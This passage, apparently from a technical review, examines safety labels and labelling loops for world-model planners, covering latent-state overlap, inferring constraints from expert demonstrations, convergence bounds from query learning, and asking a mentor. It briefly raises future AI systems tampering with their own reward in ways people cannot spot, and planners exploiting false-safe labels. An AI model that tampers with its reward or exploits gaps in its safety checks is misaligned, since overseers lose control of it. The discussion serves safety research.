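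To find out in advance whether a camera shows enough, Kim and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an image removes:

```
share removed = ( H(Y) − H(Y | X) ) / H(Y)
```

Y is the safety label, X is the image, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is 0 if the image gives no information about the label and 1 if the image fully determines it.

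Colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty about the wax, infrared images 80%, and the two together 85%. Classification accuracy made the gap look much smaller, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared. If 85% of frames are safe, a classifier that always predicts "safe" is right 85% of the time but removes no uncertainty. The researchers estimated these shares with a simple linear classifier, so a more complex one might get more information from the same images.

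A person who labels colour pictures of the pan faces much the same problem as the colour-only classifier. They might judge by how melted the wax looks and give consistent but often wrong answers. Kim and colleagues could use infrared labels because they had real recordings. For an imagined clip, the world model would also have to predict the infrared picture.

A third world model comes close to this. It received only colour images but had to reproduce both colour and infrared images during training. The extra training couldn't add information to a colour image, so the model's input removed only a measured 15% of the uncertainty. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but too early and at less consistent temperatures. On the infrared scale, where 0.75 counted as overheating, it acted at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.70 for the filter with both cameras. The filter had learned that lifting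 the pan helps, but it couldn't determine how hot the wax was. An infrared image imagined by this model would probably be a poor basis for labels.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a frame counted as unsafe if more than five grains had spilled. Colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice had spilled, but they didn't show whether a bottle that was about to tilt had any rice in it. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that then caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

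In an imagined clip of such a movement, the bottle tilts and no rice comes out. A labeller would correctly mark the clip as safe because it shows no spill, but the world model's prediction is wrong.

Kim and colleagues then made both filters more cautious, using recorded spills to set thresholds that would let about 12% of spills through. The colour-only filter had to reject any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow movements up to 24%. With a full bottle, both filters now allowed a spill in 14% of trials. But with an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the colour-only filter allowed 18% of pours, while the filter with touch allowed 60%.

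### Two states with one latent vector

The information may also be in the camera image and disappear when the encoder compresses it. Suppose that state A is safe, state B is unsafe, and the encoder gives both the same latent vector z. A classifier that works from the latent state then has to give them the same label:

```
label(A) = label(z) = label(B)
```

Suppose a safe state A and an unsafe state B share the same latent state z. Labelling z "safe" makes B a false-safe state, while labelling it "unsafe" makes A a false alarm. Mootz and colleagues prove that this holds for every filter that uses only the latent state and the proposed action, so neither a larger classifier nor more labels can get both states right.

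Relabelling can look like progress here. Suppose the training data contain 30 "safe" answers for A and 20 "unsafe" answers for B. A classifier fitted to them gives z a 40% chance of being unsafe, which is below a threshold of 50%, so it marks z as safe. The agent enters B, and the team adds 20 more "unsafe" answers for B. The estimate rises to 40 out of 70, or 57%, so B is no longer false-safe, but the agent now refuses to enter A. If the team adds enough correct labels for A, B becomes false-safe again.

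When the states are imagined, a labeller can't label A and B differently, because the decoder receives only z and so produces the same image for both.

In practice, two recorded states almost never have exactly the same latent vector. Mootz and colleagues therefore sorted similar latent vectors into 100 groups and similar actions into 9, which gives 900 cells. They then measured the overlap, the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous action. This small example has three cells:

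| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions | Must a filter refuse the cell to accept no danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | Yes |

The overlap is 50 out of 100 safe actions. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least half of the safe actions to refuse every dangerous one in the data. A single dangerous action in cell 2 forces the filter to refuse 30 safe ones, so the overlap depends on cell size as well as on the encoder.

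The researchers used the overlap to compare three designs in their ball maze, where the world model's encoder had left out the position of a block. In the first design, the filter used the world model's latent state unchanged. In the second, they added the safety labels to the world model's training. The third had a separate safety encoder, which took the same camera images as the world model, along with the ball's position and speed, and compressed them to 20 numbers. This encoder learned only from safety information, and the planner still used the original world model.

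| | Original latent state | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Dangers caused by the block that the filter accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Paired scenes told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals that the planner reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Each filter had a threshold meant to let through about 2% of dangerous actions. The filters refused fewer safe actions than expected from the overlap because each used a trained classifier, which could make different decisions within a cell.

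The separate safety encoder cut refusals by about half, and the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little. The safety encoder's advantage held when the number of groups of latent vectors changed. With 50 groups, its overlap was 52–54%, compared with at least 97% for the others. With 200 groups, it was 37%, compared with 78–86%.

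With the safety encoder's filter, 6% of episodes ended in a collision with a wall, compared with 1% or less with the other two filters and 37% with no filter. The filters that stopped the ball more often also gave it fewer chances to hit anything. A classifier given the exact positions of the ball and block refused 26% of safe actions, compared with the safety encoder's 16%, so the refusal rate depends partly on how well each classifier learned and not only on what information it had. The study covers one maze and one world model.

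The separate encoder is limited in the labelling loop because it needs a camera image. The agent has one when it is about to take an action, but not for a state ten steps into an imagined plan. A picture decoded from the planner's latent state wouldn't show the block, because the latent state doesn't contain it. The world model would also have to predict the safety encoder's 20 numbers, which Mootz and colleagues didn't test.

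A loop that updates the planner's own encoder after each round also has to retrain the world model. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed vision encoders with encoders trained further along with the safety filter. The extra training substantially improved collision avoidance, but it also changed the latent states, so the world model trained on the old ones no longer worked with the new encoder.

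### People, simulators and vision-language models

| Labeller | What it judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The decoded picture | Slow, and has to guess when the picture leaves something out |
| Vision-language model | The decoded picture | Lacks the same information and adds its own errors |
| Trusted simulator | The true states after a replay of the actions | Detects only the failures that someone programmed |
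| Expert's recorded behaviour | Whether an imagined plan earns more than the expert did | Needs a near-optimal expert and the right reward |

People can recognise a danger that nobody wrote down beforehand, so they are useful for finding new kinds of hazard. They are less reliable at judging distances, as the scores in the apple task showed. The labelling was also monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness from a slow interface. If two people labelled the same clips, their disagreements would show where they are guessing, but both can give the same wrong answer if the hazard isn't visible in the picture.

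A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. It could label far more clips than people have time for, but it judges the same decoded pictures, so it can't determine the temperature of the wax either. It would also need an explicit way to decline, because otherwise it may name a hazard or call a scene safe when the picture doesn't support either answer. The most serious risk is that it consistently calls a certain hazard safe, because the planner can then return to that hazard every round and have the wrong label confirmed. Engineers would therefore have to compare its answers with trusted ones on clips that the planner chose, since its accuracy on ordinary pictures could mislead them, just as the average accuracy of a safety label does.

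A simulator can label a state without using an image. Tabbara and colleagues took all their failure labels from the simulators of four environments. In one, a car had to stay away from obstacles, and the simulator measured the distance to the nearest one. In another, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl, and the simulator recorded only whether the robot's hand touched it. The team labelled 3,000 episodes of the humanoid and 2,000 of the car this way.

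The distance is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because it shows how close the car came to a collision. The team trained the car's safety filter directly on this distance. For the humanoid, they first had to train a classifier on the contact labels and use its output as a graded score.

A simulator applies its definition of failure exactly, even if the definition is too narrow. If the humanoid knocks the apple to the floor without touching the bowl, the simulator records no failure. Simulators also can't evaluate a latent vector, because they work with positions and speeds. To label an imagined plan, engineers have to replay its actions in the simulator, as in the previous section, and label the true states that result. They then need to encode the simulator's images before the classifier can learn from them.

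### Inferring a hazard from what an expert avoids

Recordings of skilled operators avoiding hazards contain some of the information that safety labels would, even though the operators label nothing. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) looks for imagined plans that would have received more reward than the expert's own actions. If the expert passed up an easy way to get more reward, the expert may have known that it was forbidden.

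On the grid from the first section, an expert who knows about the hazard in the middle takes the six-move detour and earns 4 points. An imagined agent that goes straight across earns 6. An expert who wanted the highest score would have gone straight across if that were safe, so something on the straight route must be unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues automate this comparison. They take a short stretch of an expert recording and add random noise to the actions. They then run both the original and the altered actions through a learned world model from the same starting state and calculate

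```
return = Σ γ^h · r(s_h, a_h)  +  γ^H · V(s_H)
```

The sum covers the H steps of the stretch, from h = 0 to H − 1. The task reward r is known, γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight, and V estimates the reward still to come from the final state. Without V, a plan could score well by collecting reward quickly, even if it ended in a state that offered little further reward. If the altered actions have a higher return than the expert's, the method trains the classifier to mark them as a violation.

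At least one step of the better plan must break a rule, because the expert was already earning the most that the rules allow. If every step were allowed, the expert could have followed the plan, continued from its end in the best permitted way, and earned more in total.

The proof doesn't show which step is unsafe. On the grid, the expert's detour also passes through the second and fourth cells of the straight route, so only the middle cell could be the unsafe one. In general, the method raises the average danger score of all the states on the suspicious plan, while another part of the training keeps the expert's states marked as safe. A harmless state that appears only on suspicious plans can therefore be marked as unsafe.

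In four simulated mazes, the researchers compared the learned forbidden regions with the true ones. They divided the area in both regions by the area in either, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averaged 0.71, while an earlier method called ICSDICE averaged 0.43, even though it also received recordings that could include violations. A planner using the new method's maps spent 4% to 9% of its time steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Some of that time was due to the controller cutting corners, which brought the figure to 6% in one maze even with the true map. In five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, although the robot also earned less reward in three of them.

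The inference fails when the expert had another reason to pass up the reward. If a driver takes the long way round out of habit, the method wrongly marks the short way as forbidden. The same happens if the driver cares about a smooth ride and the reward counts only speed. In tests of a related method, only the position of one boundary was unknown, and its true value was −3. The method put the boundary at −2.98 for a simulated running robot and at −2.05 for a four-legged robot. The paper on that method links the larger error to demonstrations that fitted the mathematical conditions for optimal behaviour less well. Human demonstrations may fit them even less.

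Errors in the world model can also cause wrong labels. An altered plan may seem to earn more reward only because the model mispredicts where it leads, and the classifier then learns to mark harmless actions as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues keep the altered plans close to the recordings, but they acknowledge that the results still depend on the model's accuracy away from the recordings.

The method also misses hazards that the expert can avoid without taking a longer route. The grid has another hazard in the bottom row. The best route through it takes six moves, the same as the expert's detour, so the expert's avoiding it is no evidence that it is unsafe. Missing this hazard does no harm while the task stays the same, but if the goal moves to the bottom row, the planner may go straight through the unmarked hazard.

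None of this requires a person to look at a picture. An expert who can feel the heat of the pan will lift it in time, so the recording contains evidence of a temperature limit that a colour camera can't show. The classifier can learn the limit only if the latent state contains something related to temperature. In a labelling loop, it would be sensible to ask a person or a simulator about any plan that beats the expert, because the plan might be forbidden, a real improvement, or the result of a world-model error.

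### Hazards that people can't recognise

ReQueST relies on people recognising unsafe states, or at least a wider area around them. Rahtz and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for current practical tasks but not necessarily for future AI systems, which might tamper with their own reward in ways that look normal to a person. In the study's arena, people could spot tampering easily because the instructions told them to watch for contact with the red blocks.

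Some decisions are also too complex for one person to judge from a clip. Reddy and colleagues' examples are running a public transport system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments. A treatment can look sensible at every visit and still cause harm years later.

Both teams suggest having other AI systems help the labeller, which researchers call scalable oversight. In recursive reward modelling, people train assistants on smaller evaluation tasks that people can judge themselves, then use the assistants to evaluate harder ones. For a treatment plan, one assistant might look for dangerous drug combinations and another estimate long-term side effects, while a doctor makes the final decision. Iterated amplification breaks a hard question into easier ones, has AI assistants answer them, and trains the next assistant on the combined answers. Rahtz and colleagues also mention debate, in which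 two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

Neither team tested these ideas with ReQueST. If the assistants are learned models, they can have false-safe states too. A planner that searches for plans the assisted labeller approves may find those states. An assistant can't recover information that is missing from its input. To help a labeller notice overheating wax, it would need the infrared readings as well as the colour picture.

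## Must the loop converge?

The loop doesn't always converge. For example, when two states share a latent vector, relabelling can keep moving the error from one to the other. Under strict enough assumptions, though, the loop must finish, and its final plan is the best safe one.

### A case in which the loop must finish

Suppose that all of the following hold:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the world model predicts every step correctly.
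- The planner compares every plan up to a fixed length and returns the highest-scoring one that passes only through states marked safe.
- The labeller checks every state on that plan and always answers correctly.
- The safety label is a table, so a correction changes one entry and nothing else.
- The table contains no false alarms at the start.
- At least one plan is truly safe, such as standing still.

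Let F be the set of unsafe states that the model marks as safe. Every state on the returned plan is labelled safe, so any unsafe state the labeller finds there belongs to F. Correcting its label removes it from F, and no state enters F because no other label changes. If the labeller finds no unsafe state, the plan is truly safe and the loop stops. If F starts with 40 states, at most 40 rounds can end in a correction, so the loop returns a truly safe plan by round 41. If each plan has 50 states, the labeller gives at most 41 × 50 = 2,050 answers.

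The final plan is also the best safe plan. Corrections apply only to states that are actually unsafe, so every plan that is actually safe is still labeled safe in the last round. The planner compared all of these plans with the one it returned, and none scored higher.

Each correction only removes candidate plans, so the predicted score can't rise between rounds. On the grid, it fell from 6 to 4. The score in any round is therefore an upper limit on what the best safe plan can earn. Engineers who stop early and use a fallback plan they know is safe can subtract its score from that limit to see how much reward they might be giving up.

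### Dropping the assumptions

If the table starts with false alarms, the count of 40 still holds and the final plan is still safe. It may not be the best safe plan, because a false alarm can block a better one.

Labelling errors are more serious. Suppose the labeller overlooks a hazard 5% of the time, and the loop has to get past 40 plans with one hazard each. The first oversight ends the loop, because the plan appears to be safe. The chance of catching all 40 hazards is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If two people check every state independently and either can mark it unsafe, they both overlook a given hazard only 0.25% of the time, and that chance rises to about 90%. However, the second checker adds false alarms, and two people looking at the same blurred picture won't make independent mistakes.

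A planner that samples candidate plans can miss a high-scoring plan that passes through a hazard and return a safe plan instead. The loop then stops, even though another search with different random numbers might have found the hazard. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of check. A correctness query always returns a counterexample if there is one, while a counterexample query may return nothing even when the guess is wrong. A sampling planner provides only the second, weaker kind of check.

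The proof also requires an exact world model, because relabelling states can't correct wrong predictions. It also requires safety to be a strict condition, because a planner may still choose a path through states marked unsafe if they only add a penalty.

The central step of the proof fails when a neural network replaces the table, because retraining on one answer also changes the labels of other states. If there are 40 false-safe states at the start, and each round fixes one but creates two new ones, there will be 80 after 40 rounds.

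A weaker version of the proof still holds if the network fits every stored answer exactly after each retraining. Once the labeller has corrected an unsafe state, that state can't become false-safe again, so the number of corrections can't exceed the number of truly unsafe states. In an environment with 10,000 states, 600 of them unsafe, the limit rises from 40 to 600. The final plan is safe but may not be the best, because retraining can also create false alarms.

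Ordinary training doesn't guarantee an exact fit. A network that matches 99.9% of 5,000 stored labels gets five wrong, and the planner can return to any of those five states that looks rewarding. Counting states also isn't useful when there are too many. For example, a latent vector of 20 numbers, each with ten distinguishable values, has 10²⁰ possible states.

### Counting hypotheses instead of states

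A correction can fix more than one state if the designer knows something about the shape of the hazards. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner that guesses an unknown set and asks whether the guess is exactly right, which she called an equivalence query. The reply is either "yes" or a counterexample, an item that is in the guess or the unknown set but not both.

In one of her examples, the unknown set contains all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. The learner guesses that the first hand wins if it has two or three cards of the same value. A pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample, because the first hand fits the guess but loses.

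In the labelling loop, the guess is the set of states marked safe, and the planner and labeller together supply the counterexample. Suppose the designer can list a million possible maps of the safe states and knows that one of them is correct. The learner marks a state as safe if more than half of the remaining maps do. Each counterexample shows that the majority was wrong about a state, which rules out at least half of the remaining maps. After 19 counterexamples, at most 1,000,000 / 2¹⁹ ≈ 1.9 maps remain, so only the correct one is left. With N maps, there can be at most log₂ N counterexamples. If the learner instead tried the maps one by one, it could need 999,999 counterexamples to reach the correct one.

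This halving argument works for any choice of counterexamples, so the bound still holds if the planner always finds the highest-reward hazard. However, a maximum-reward search finds only false-safe states. Angluin calls this kind of check a subset query, because it tests whether the set marked safe lies inside the truly safe set. Each false-safe counterexample still halves the list, so there can be at most 19, but the loop may then stop with some safe states still marked unsafe.

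As an extreme case, suppose that exactly one of 1,024 cells is safe, so there are 1,024 possible maps. Each cell is unsafe in 1,023 of them, so the majority vote marks every cell unsafe. Correcting the one false alarm would reveal the safe cell, but the planner then has no plan to propose, so the false alarm is never corrected.

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, counted mistakes instead of queries. In his setting, an opponent picks states to cause as many mistakes as possible, and the learner labels each one before it gets the correct answer. The number of mistakes the opponent can force on even the best learner is now called the Littlestone dimension of the set of possible maps. For the single safe cell, this dimension is 1.

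Littlestone also proved that the two counts are nearly equal. A learner that makes at most M mistakes can be turned into one that needs at most M + 1 equivalence queries, and a learner that needs Q queries can be turned into one that makes at most Q mistakes.

A mistake bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. The opponent could repeat one familiar state a million times before showing a new one. Similarly, a sampling planner can return safe plans for many rounds before it finds the next hazard. With an exact planner, one round without a counterexample is enough to show that the loop has converged.

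The majority vote is also impractical because, as Angluin notes, listing the remaining hypotheses explicitly is infeasible for most problems. A loop that trains one network produces a single hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If every guess must be one of the 1,024 maps with a single safe cell, the learner may need 1,023 guesses, because each wrong guess may rule out only the cell it marked as safe.

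*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) found that this worst case depends on how the counterexamples are chosen. After a wrong guess, the guess and the truth differ at only two cells, the one wrongly marked safe and the truly safe one. A random counterexample has a 50% chance of being the safe cell, so two counterexamples are enough on average.

They proved that, for a finite set of hypotheses, the expected number of rounds is at most a constant multiple of the Littlestone dimension if the source of counterexamples is "symmetric", meaning that its choice would stay the same if the guess and the truth swapped places. A maximum-reward search isn't symmetric, because swapping the guess and the truth turns every false-safe state into a false alarm, which the search doesn't look for. Their result therefore doesn't cover a loop that uses only this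 search.

The result also requires a finite set of hypotheses. In an example from Braverman and colleagues, the learner must find one special number among the positive whole numbers. The Littlestone dimension is still 1, but if random counterexamples favour small numbers and the special number is very large, almost every counterexample shows only that the current guess was wrong.

### A boundary that the loop never reaches

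Even a single speed limit can involve infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose a robot earns more reward the faster it takes a bend, but tips over above 0.7 metres per second. The engineers know only that the limit lies between 0 and 1. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the fastest speed known to be safe and the slowest known to be unsafe. The planner picks the fastest speed marked safe, which is the boundary itself.

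| Round | Speed tried | Answer | The limit lies between | Width of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Safe | 0.500 and 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | Unsafe | 0.500 and 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Safe | 0.625 and 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.688 | Safe | 0.688 and 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.719 | Unsafe | 0.688 and 0.719 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.703 | Unsafe | 0.688 and 0.703 | 0.016 |

Each answer halves the gap. It is about 0.001 after 10 rounds and about a millionth after 20, but it never reaches zero. New false-safe counterexamples keep appearing, each closer to 0.7 than the one before. While the boundary is above 0.7, infinitely many speeds are false-safe, so there is no finite count, like the 40 in the proof, that can fall to zero.

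An opponent could force at most 10 mistakes with 1,024 possible speed limits, but the Littlestone dimension is infinite if there are infinitely many. Littlestone used such limits to show how far his measure can differ from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of states that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. The VC dimension of speed limits is 1, because no limit marks a faster speed as safe and a slower one as unsafe. A low VC dimension means that a learner needs few random examples, but it doesn't limit the mistakes caused by an opponent who keeps choosing speeds near the boundary, much as a planner does when its goal is to go as fast as possible.

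In practice, the gap only has to shrink to the precision with which the robot can hold its speed. If that precision is 0.01 metres per second, seven rounds are enough. But the loop has to continue after the labeller approves a plan. If it stopped at the first safe plan, as it does in the finite case, the robot would permanently drive at 0.5 metres per second.

How quickly the loop converges also depends on how far the classifier generalises from each answer. Suppose it starts by marking every speed up to 1 as safe and lowers the boundary by only 0.001 after each counterexample. It then needs about 300 counterexamples to reach 0.7.

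### Marking as safe only what the answers imply

The classifier can avoid all false-safe states by marking as safe only the speeds that the labeller's answers imply are safe. On the bend, these are the speeds up to the fastest one the labeller has approved. After round 6, the deployed label allows speeds up to 0.688, so the robot goes about 0.012 slower than it safely could.

This works only if every speed below an approved one is also safe. If the robot's load shakes loose between 0.30 and 0.35, approving 0.5 wrongly marks that range as safe. GoOSE's safe set can also contain hazards if safety changes faster than the algorithm assumes.

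The planner's proposals also don't reveal when a label is too cautious. If the fastest approved speed is 0.5, the planner proposes 0.5 and the labeller approves it again. To find faster safe speeds, the query search has to try speeds that the deployed label still forbids, such as 0.75. Trying them in an imagined clip takes only the labeller's time.

One of Angluin's learning methods works this way for rules with several conditions. Suppose a state is unsafe if the road is icy and the car is fast, or if it is dark and the road is narrow. The learner starts by forbidding every combination of up to two conditions. Each time it finds out that a state it rejected is safe, it drops the forbidden combinations that the state contains. It never drops a dangerous combination, because no safe state contains one. Every state it marks safe is therefore safe, as long as no hazard needs more than two conditions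 to describe it.

With n yes-or-no features and combinations of up to k conditions, the method needs at most (2n + 1)ᵏ equivalence queries. For ten features and combinations of up to two conditions, the maximum is 441. All of the method's counterexamples are false alarms, meaning safe states marked unsafe, so a maximum-reward search restricted to states marked safe would never find them.

Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved that without the limit on the number of conditions, no algorithm that uses only equivalence queries can identify every such rule in polynomial time. The time needed can grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem.

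### Hazards in many dimensions

Without an assumption about the shape of the hazards, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Divide every coordinate of the latent space into ten intervals of length 0.1, and suppose that a hazard might fill any single cell. Finding that one cell is safe gives no information about the others. Finding the hazard, or ruling it out, can therefore take a check of every cell:

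| Dimensions | Cells to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 32 | 10³² |

At a billion checks per second, 10³² checks would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ years. Checking the cells in a better order doesn't help in the worst case, because the hazard may be in the last cell checked.

High dimension is much less of a problem if the hazards have a simple structure. Suppose that each state has 1,000 yes-or-no features, and that a state is unsafe if it has at least one of three particular features, but nobody knows which three. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm starts every feature with a weight of 1 and marks a state as unsafe if the weights of the features it has add up to more than 500. When the algorithm misses a hazard, it doubles the weights of the features present in that state. When it raises a false alarm, it sets the weights of the features present in the falsely marked state to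 zero.

Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes when k of the n features are relevant. With 3 relevant features out of 1,000, the limit is 61 mistakes, even though the features allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. The steps of the proof imply that at most 29 of these mistakes are missed hazards. With a million features, the overall limit rises only to 121.

A trained encoder might produce features with such a simple relationship to danger, but nothing guarantees it. The bound also fails if the encoder leaves out the hazard.

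### Do only attractive hazards matter?

A defender of the loop can reply that it doesn't have to find every hazard. In the finite case, the label marks every state on the best safe plan as safe, so the planner returns a different plan only if it scores at least as well. The loop therefore never has to correct a false-safe state that lies only on worse plans. If 1,000 of the 10³² cells are false-safe but only six lie on plans that match or beat the best safe plan, the loop makes at most six corrections.

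This is the main reason to search with a planner instead of checking cells at random, and it holds in any number of dimensions. It also holds when the task changes, if the label is a table. A new goal or starting point can lead the planner to other false-safe states, but each correction is permanent, so all the tasks together need at most 1,000 corrections.

However, the reply doesn't put a useful limit on the number of attractive hazards. A 50-step plan with two controls per step has 100 numbers to choose. Even if each control has only two settings, that makes 2¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 10³⁰. After a correction, the planner may find a plan that shifts slightly to one side and scores almost the same, but passes through cells nobody has checked. In the worst case, that plan also contains a hazard, and so does the next one. The loop finishes quickly only if few plans beat the best safe plan or if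 each correction also rules out many neighbouring plans.

The agent may also drift off the final plan. The labeller checked the cells on the plan but not the ones around it, so the proof covers only an agent that follows the plan exactly. The number of neighbouring cells grows quickly with dimension. Counting diagonals, a cell has eight neighbours in two dimensions and 3³² − 1, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, in 32 dimensions. Labelling a margin around each hazard as unsafe, as the contractors did at the cliff edge, gives some protection against small deviations.

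### What program synthesis adds

Researchers in program synthesis have studied a similar loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner proposes a program, and a verifier searches for an input on which the program violates the specification. The learner then proposes a program that handles all the inputs found so far, and the verifier searches again.

Jha and Seshia point out that the loop must terminate if there are finitely many candidate programs and every counterexample rules out at least one of them. With infinitely many candidates, termination isn't guaranteed.

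A finite number of candidates can still be far too many to rule out one at a time. A small network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. The halving argument would reduce the number of counterexamples to 32,000, but nobody could calculate the majority vote over that many settings.

Jha and Seshia also relate the number of examples to the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher who knows the answer would need to rule out every other candidate. Suppose a map of 1,000 cells can contain at most one hazard and in fact has none. The teacher has to show that all 1,000 cells are safe, because any cell left out could still contain a hazard.

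This bound applies when the learner must identify the answer from the examples alone. A verifier that always finds any existing hazard can replace all 1,000 examples with a single report that no counterexample exists, but a planner that samples can't give that assurance.

The paper also compares verifiers that return different kinds of counterexample. When the learner can store everything it has seen, it can learn the same classes of programs from arbitrary counterexamples as from the smallest ones. A verifier that returns only counterexamples below a fixed size is strictly weaker, because it can't distinguish two candidates that differ only on larger inputs. A planner with a short horizon has a similar limitation. If every search covers 20 steps from the same starting point, the loop will never correct a label on a state that takes 30 steps to reach.

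Convergence can also depend on the learner's memory. Jha and Seshia construct a class of languages that a learner can identify from arbitrary counterexamples if it keeps all its examples, but not if its memory is limited. The limited learner settles on one language and discards an example that seems to add nothing, then later needs that example to choose between two other languages. A labelling loop that retrains only on recent answers risks the same failure, so keeping the old answers is safer.

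### Retraining on the planner's own states

These results concern the label. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) proves a guarantee for repeatedly retraining the world model, even when no model in the chosen class is exactly right.

Training once on a fixed set of recordings makes model exploitation more likely where the data are sparse. One bound for this kind of training includes a factor for how much more often a situation occurs under the new policy (the rule that picks the agent's actions) than in the recordings, and this factor can be arbitrarily large.

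Their method, a version of an algorithm called DAgger, adds data from the planner's own choices. In each round, about half of the new transitions come from running the current policy, and the other half come from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's behaviour. The method retrains the model on all the data so far and plans again. The bound for the best policy found over N rounds has this form:

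```
cost of best policy  ≤  cost of comparison policy  +  planning error
                        +  c · H · (model error + regret)
```

The comparison policy can be any policy, such as an expert's. The factor c is the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a situation and how often the exploration data do, so it is at least 5 if the policy spends 5% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the data. The model error is the smallest average error any model in the class can achieve on the combined data. The regret measures how much worse the sequence of models did, on average, than the best single model in hindsight. With a suitable training method, it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it.

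The troublesome factor for the new policy is gone because the training data now include the situations the planner seeks out. Ross and Bagnell conclude that either the loop finds good policies, or no model in the class has low error on the combined data and the engineers need a better class.

The bound can be loose. H equals γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of the cost per step, where γ is the discount on future costs. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 9,900. If c is 5 and the remaining error is 0.001, the last term is 49.5, about half of the highest possible total cost of 100.

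The guarantee also applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to a mixture that picks one of the N policies at random for each run. Finding the best policy requires a way to compare them. The mixture includes the bad policies, so if one policy in 100 drives off a cliff, the mixture does so on 1% of its runs. The guarantee doesn't apply to the last policy unless the policies' behaviour converges, though in practice the last policy often performs just as well.

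Ross and Bagnell assume that the designer knows the cost of every state and action, so their result doesn't cover errors in a learned safety label. Their method also runs each new policy in the real system to collect data. For a robot near a cliff, the proof therefore relies on the trial runs that the labelling loop is meant to avoid, unless a trusted simulator can replace the robot.

### Asking a mentor instead of risking a mistake

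A low average loss isn't enough if a single mistake can be irreversible. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can match a safe mentor over its whole lifetime while asking for help less and less often.

At each step, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent never observes how risky its actions were. To learn about situations it hasn't asked about, it relies on "local generalization", the assumption that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as good in a similar one.

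In general, even this assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the rate at which the agent asks the mentor falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 over time, which means that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to infer the correct action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent has asked about 1,000 sections before it starts. It has to guess in the other 90%, and about half of its guesses are wrong, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Because the sections are so small, local generalization limits the average risk of a wrong action to 0.000025 if the assumption's constant L is 1. The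 expected number of catastrophes is still 450,000 × 0.000025 = 11.25, so the chance of avoiding them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

If the mentor's behaviour comes from a class with a finite Littlestone dimension, the agent can learn it, and both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the situations are "smooth", meaning that their probability distributions don't concentrate too heavily on any small region.

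The algorithm gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following and lowers the weights of policies that don't match the mentor's answers, which keeps the number of mistakes small. It also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. Any remaining mistake therefore happens close to a situation where that action was right, so it carries little risk.

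The guarantee weakens quickly as situations get more complex. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on the agent's rate of asking after T steps shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps if n is 1, but 2¹³⁰ (about 10³⁹) times as many if n is 32. The actual rate may fall faster than the bound.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn a high reward in an environment where some actions can't be undone.

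These mentor results don't carry over directly to imagined queries. With a mentor, the agent meets real situations in an order it doesn't fully control, and it has to decide whether to ask before a wrong action causes lasting harm. ReQueST avoids both problems because it generates the situations itself. But the mentor responds to the real situation, so there is no prediction error from a world model.

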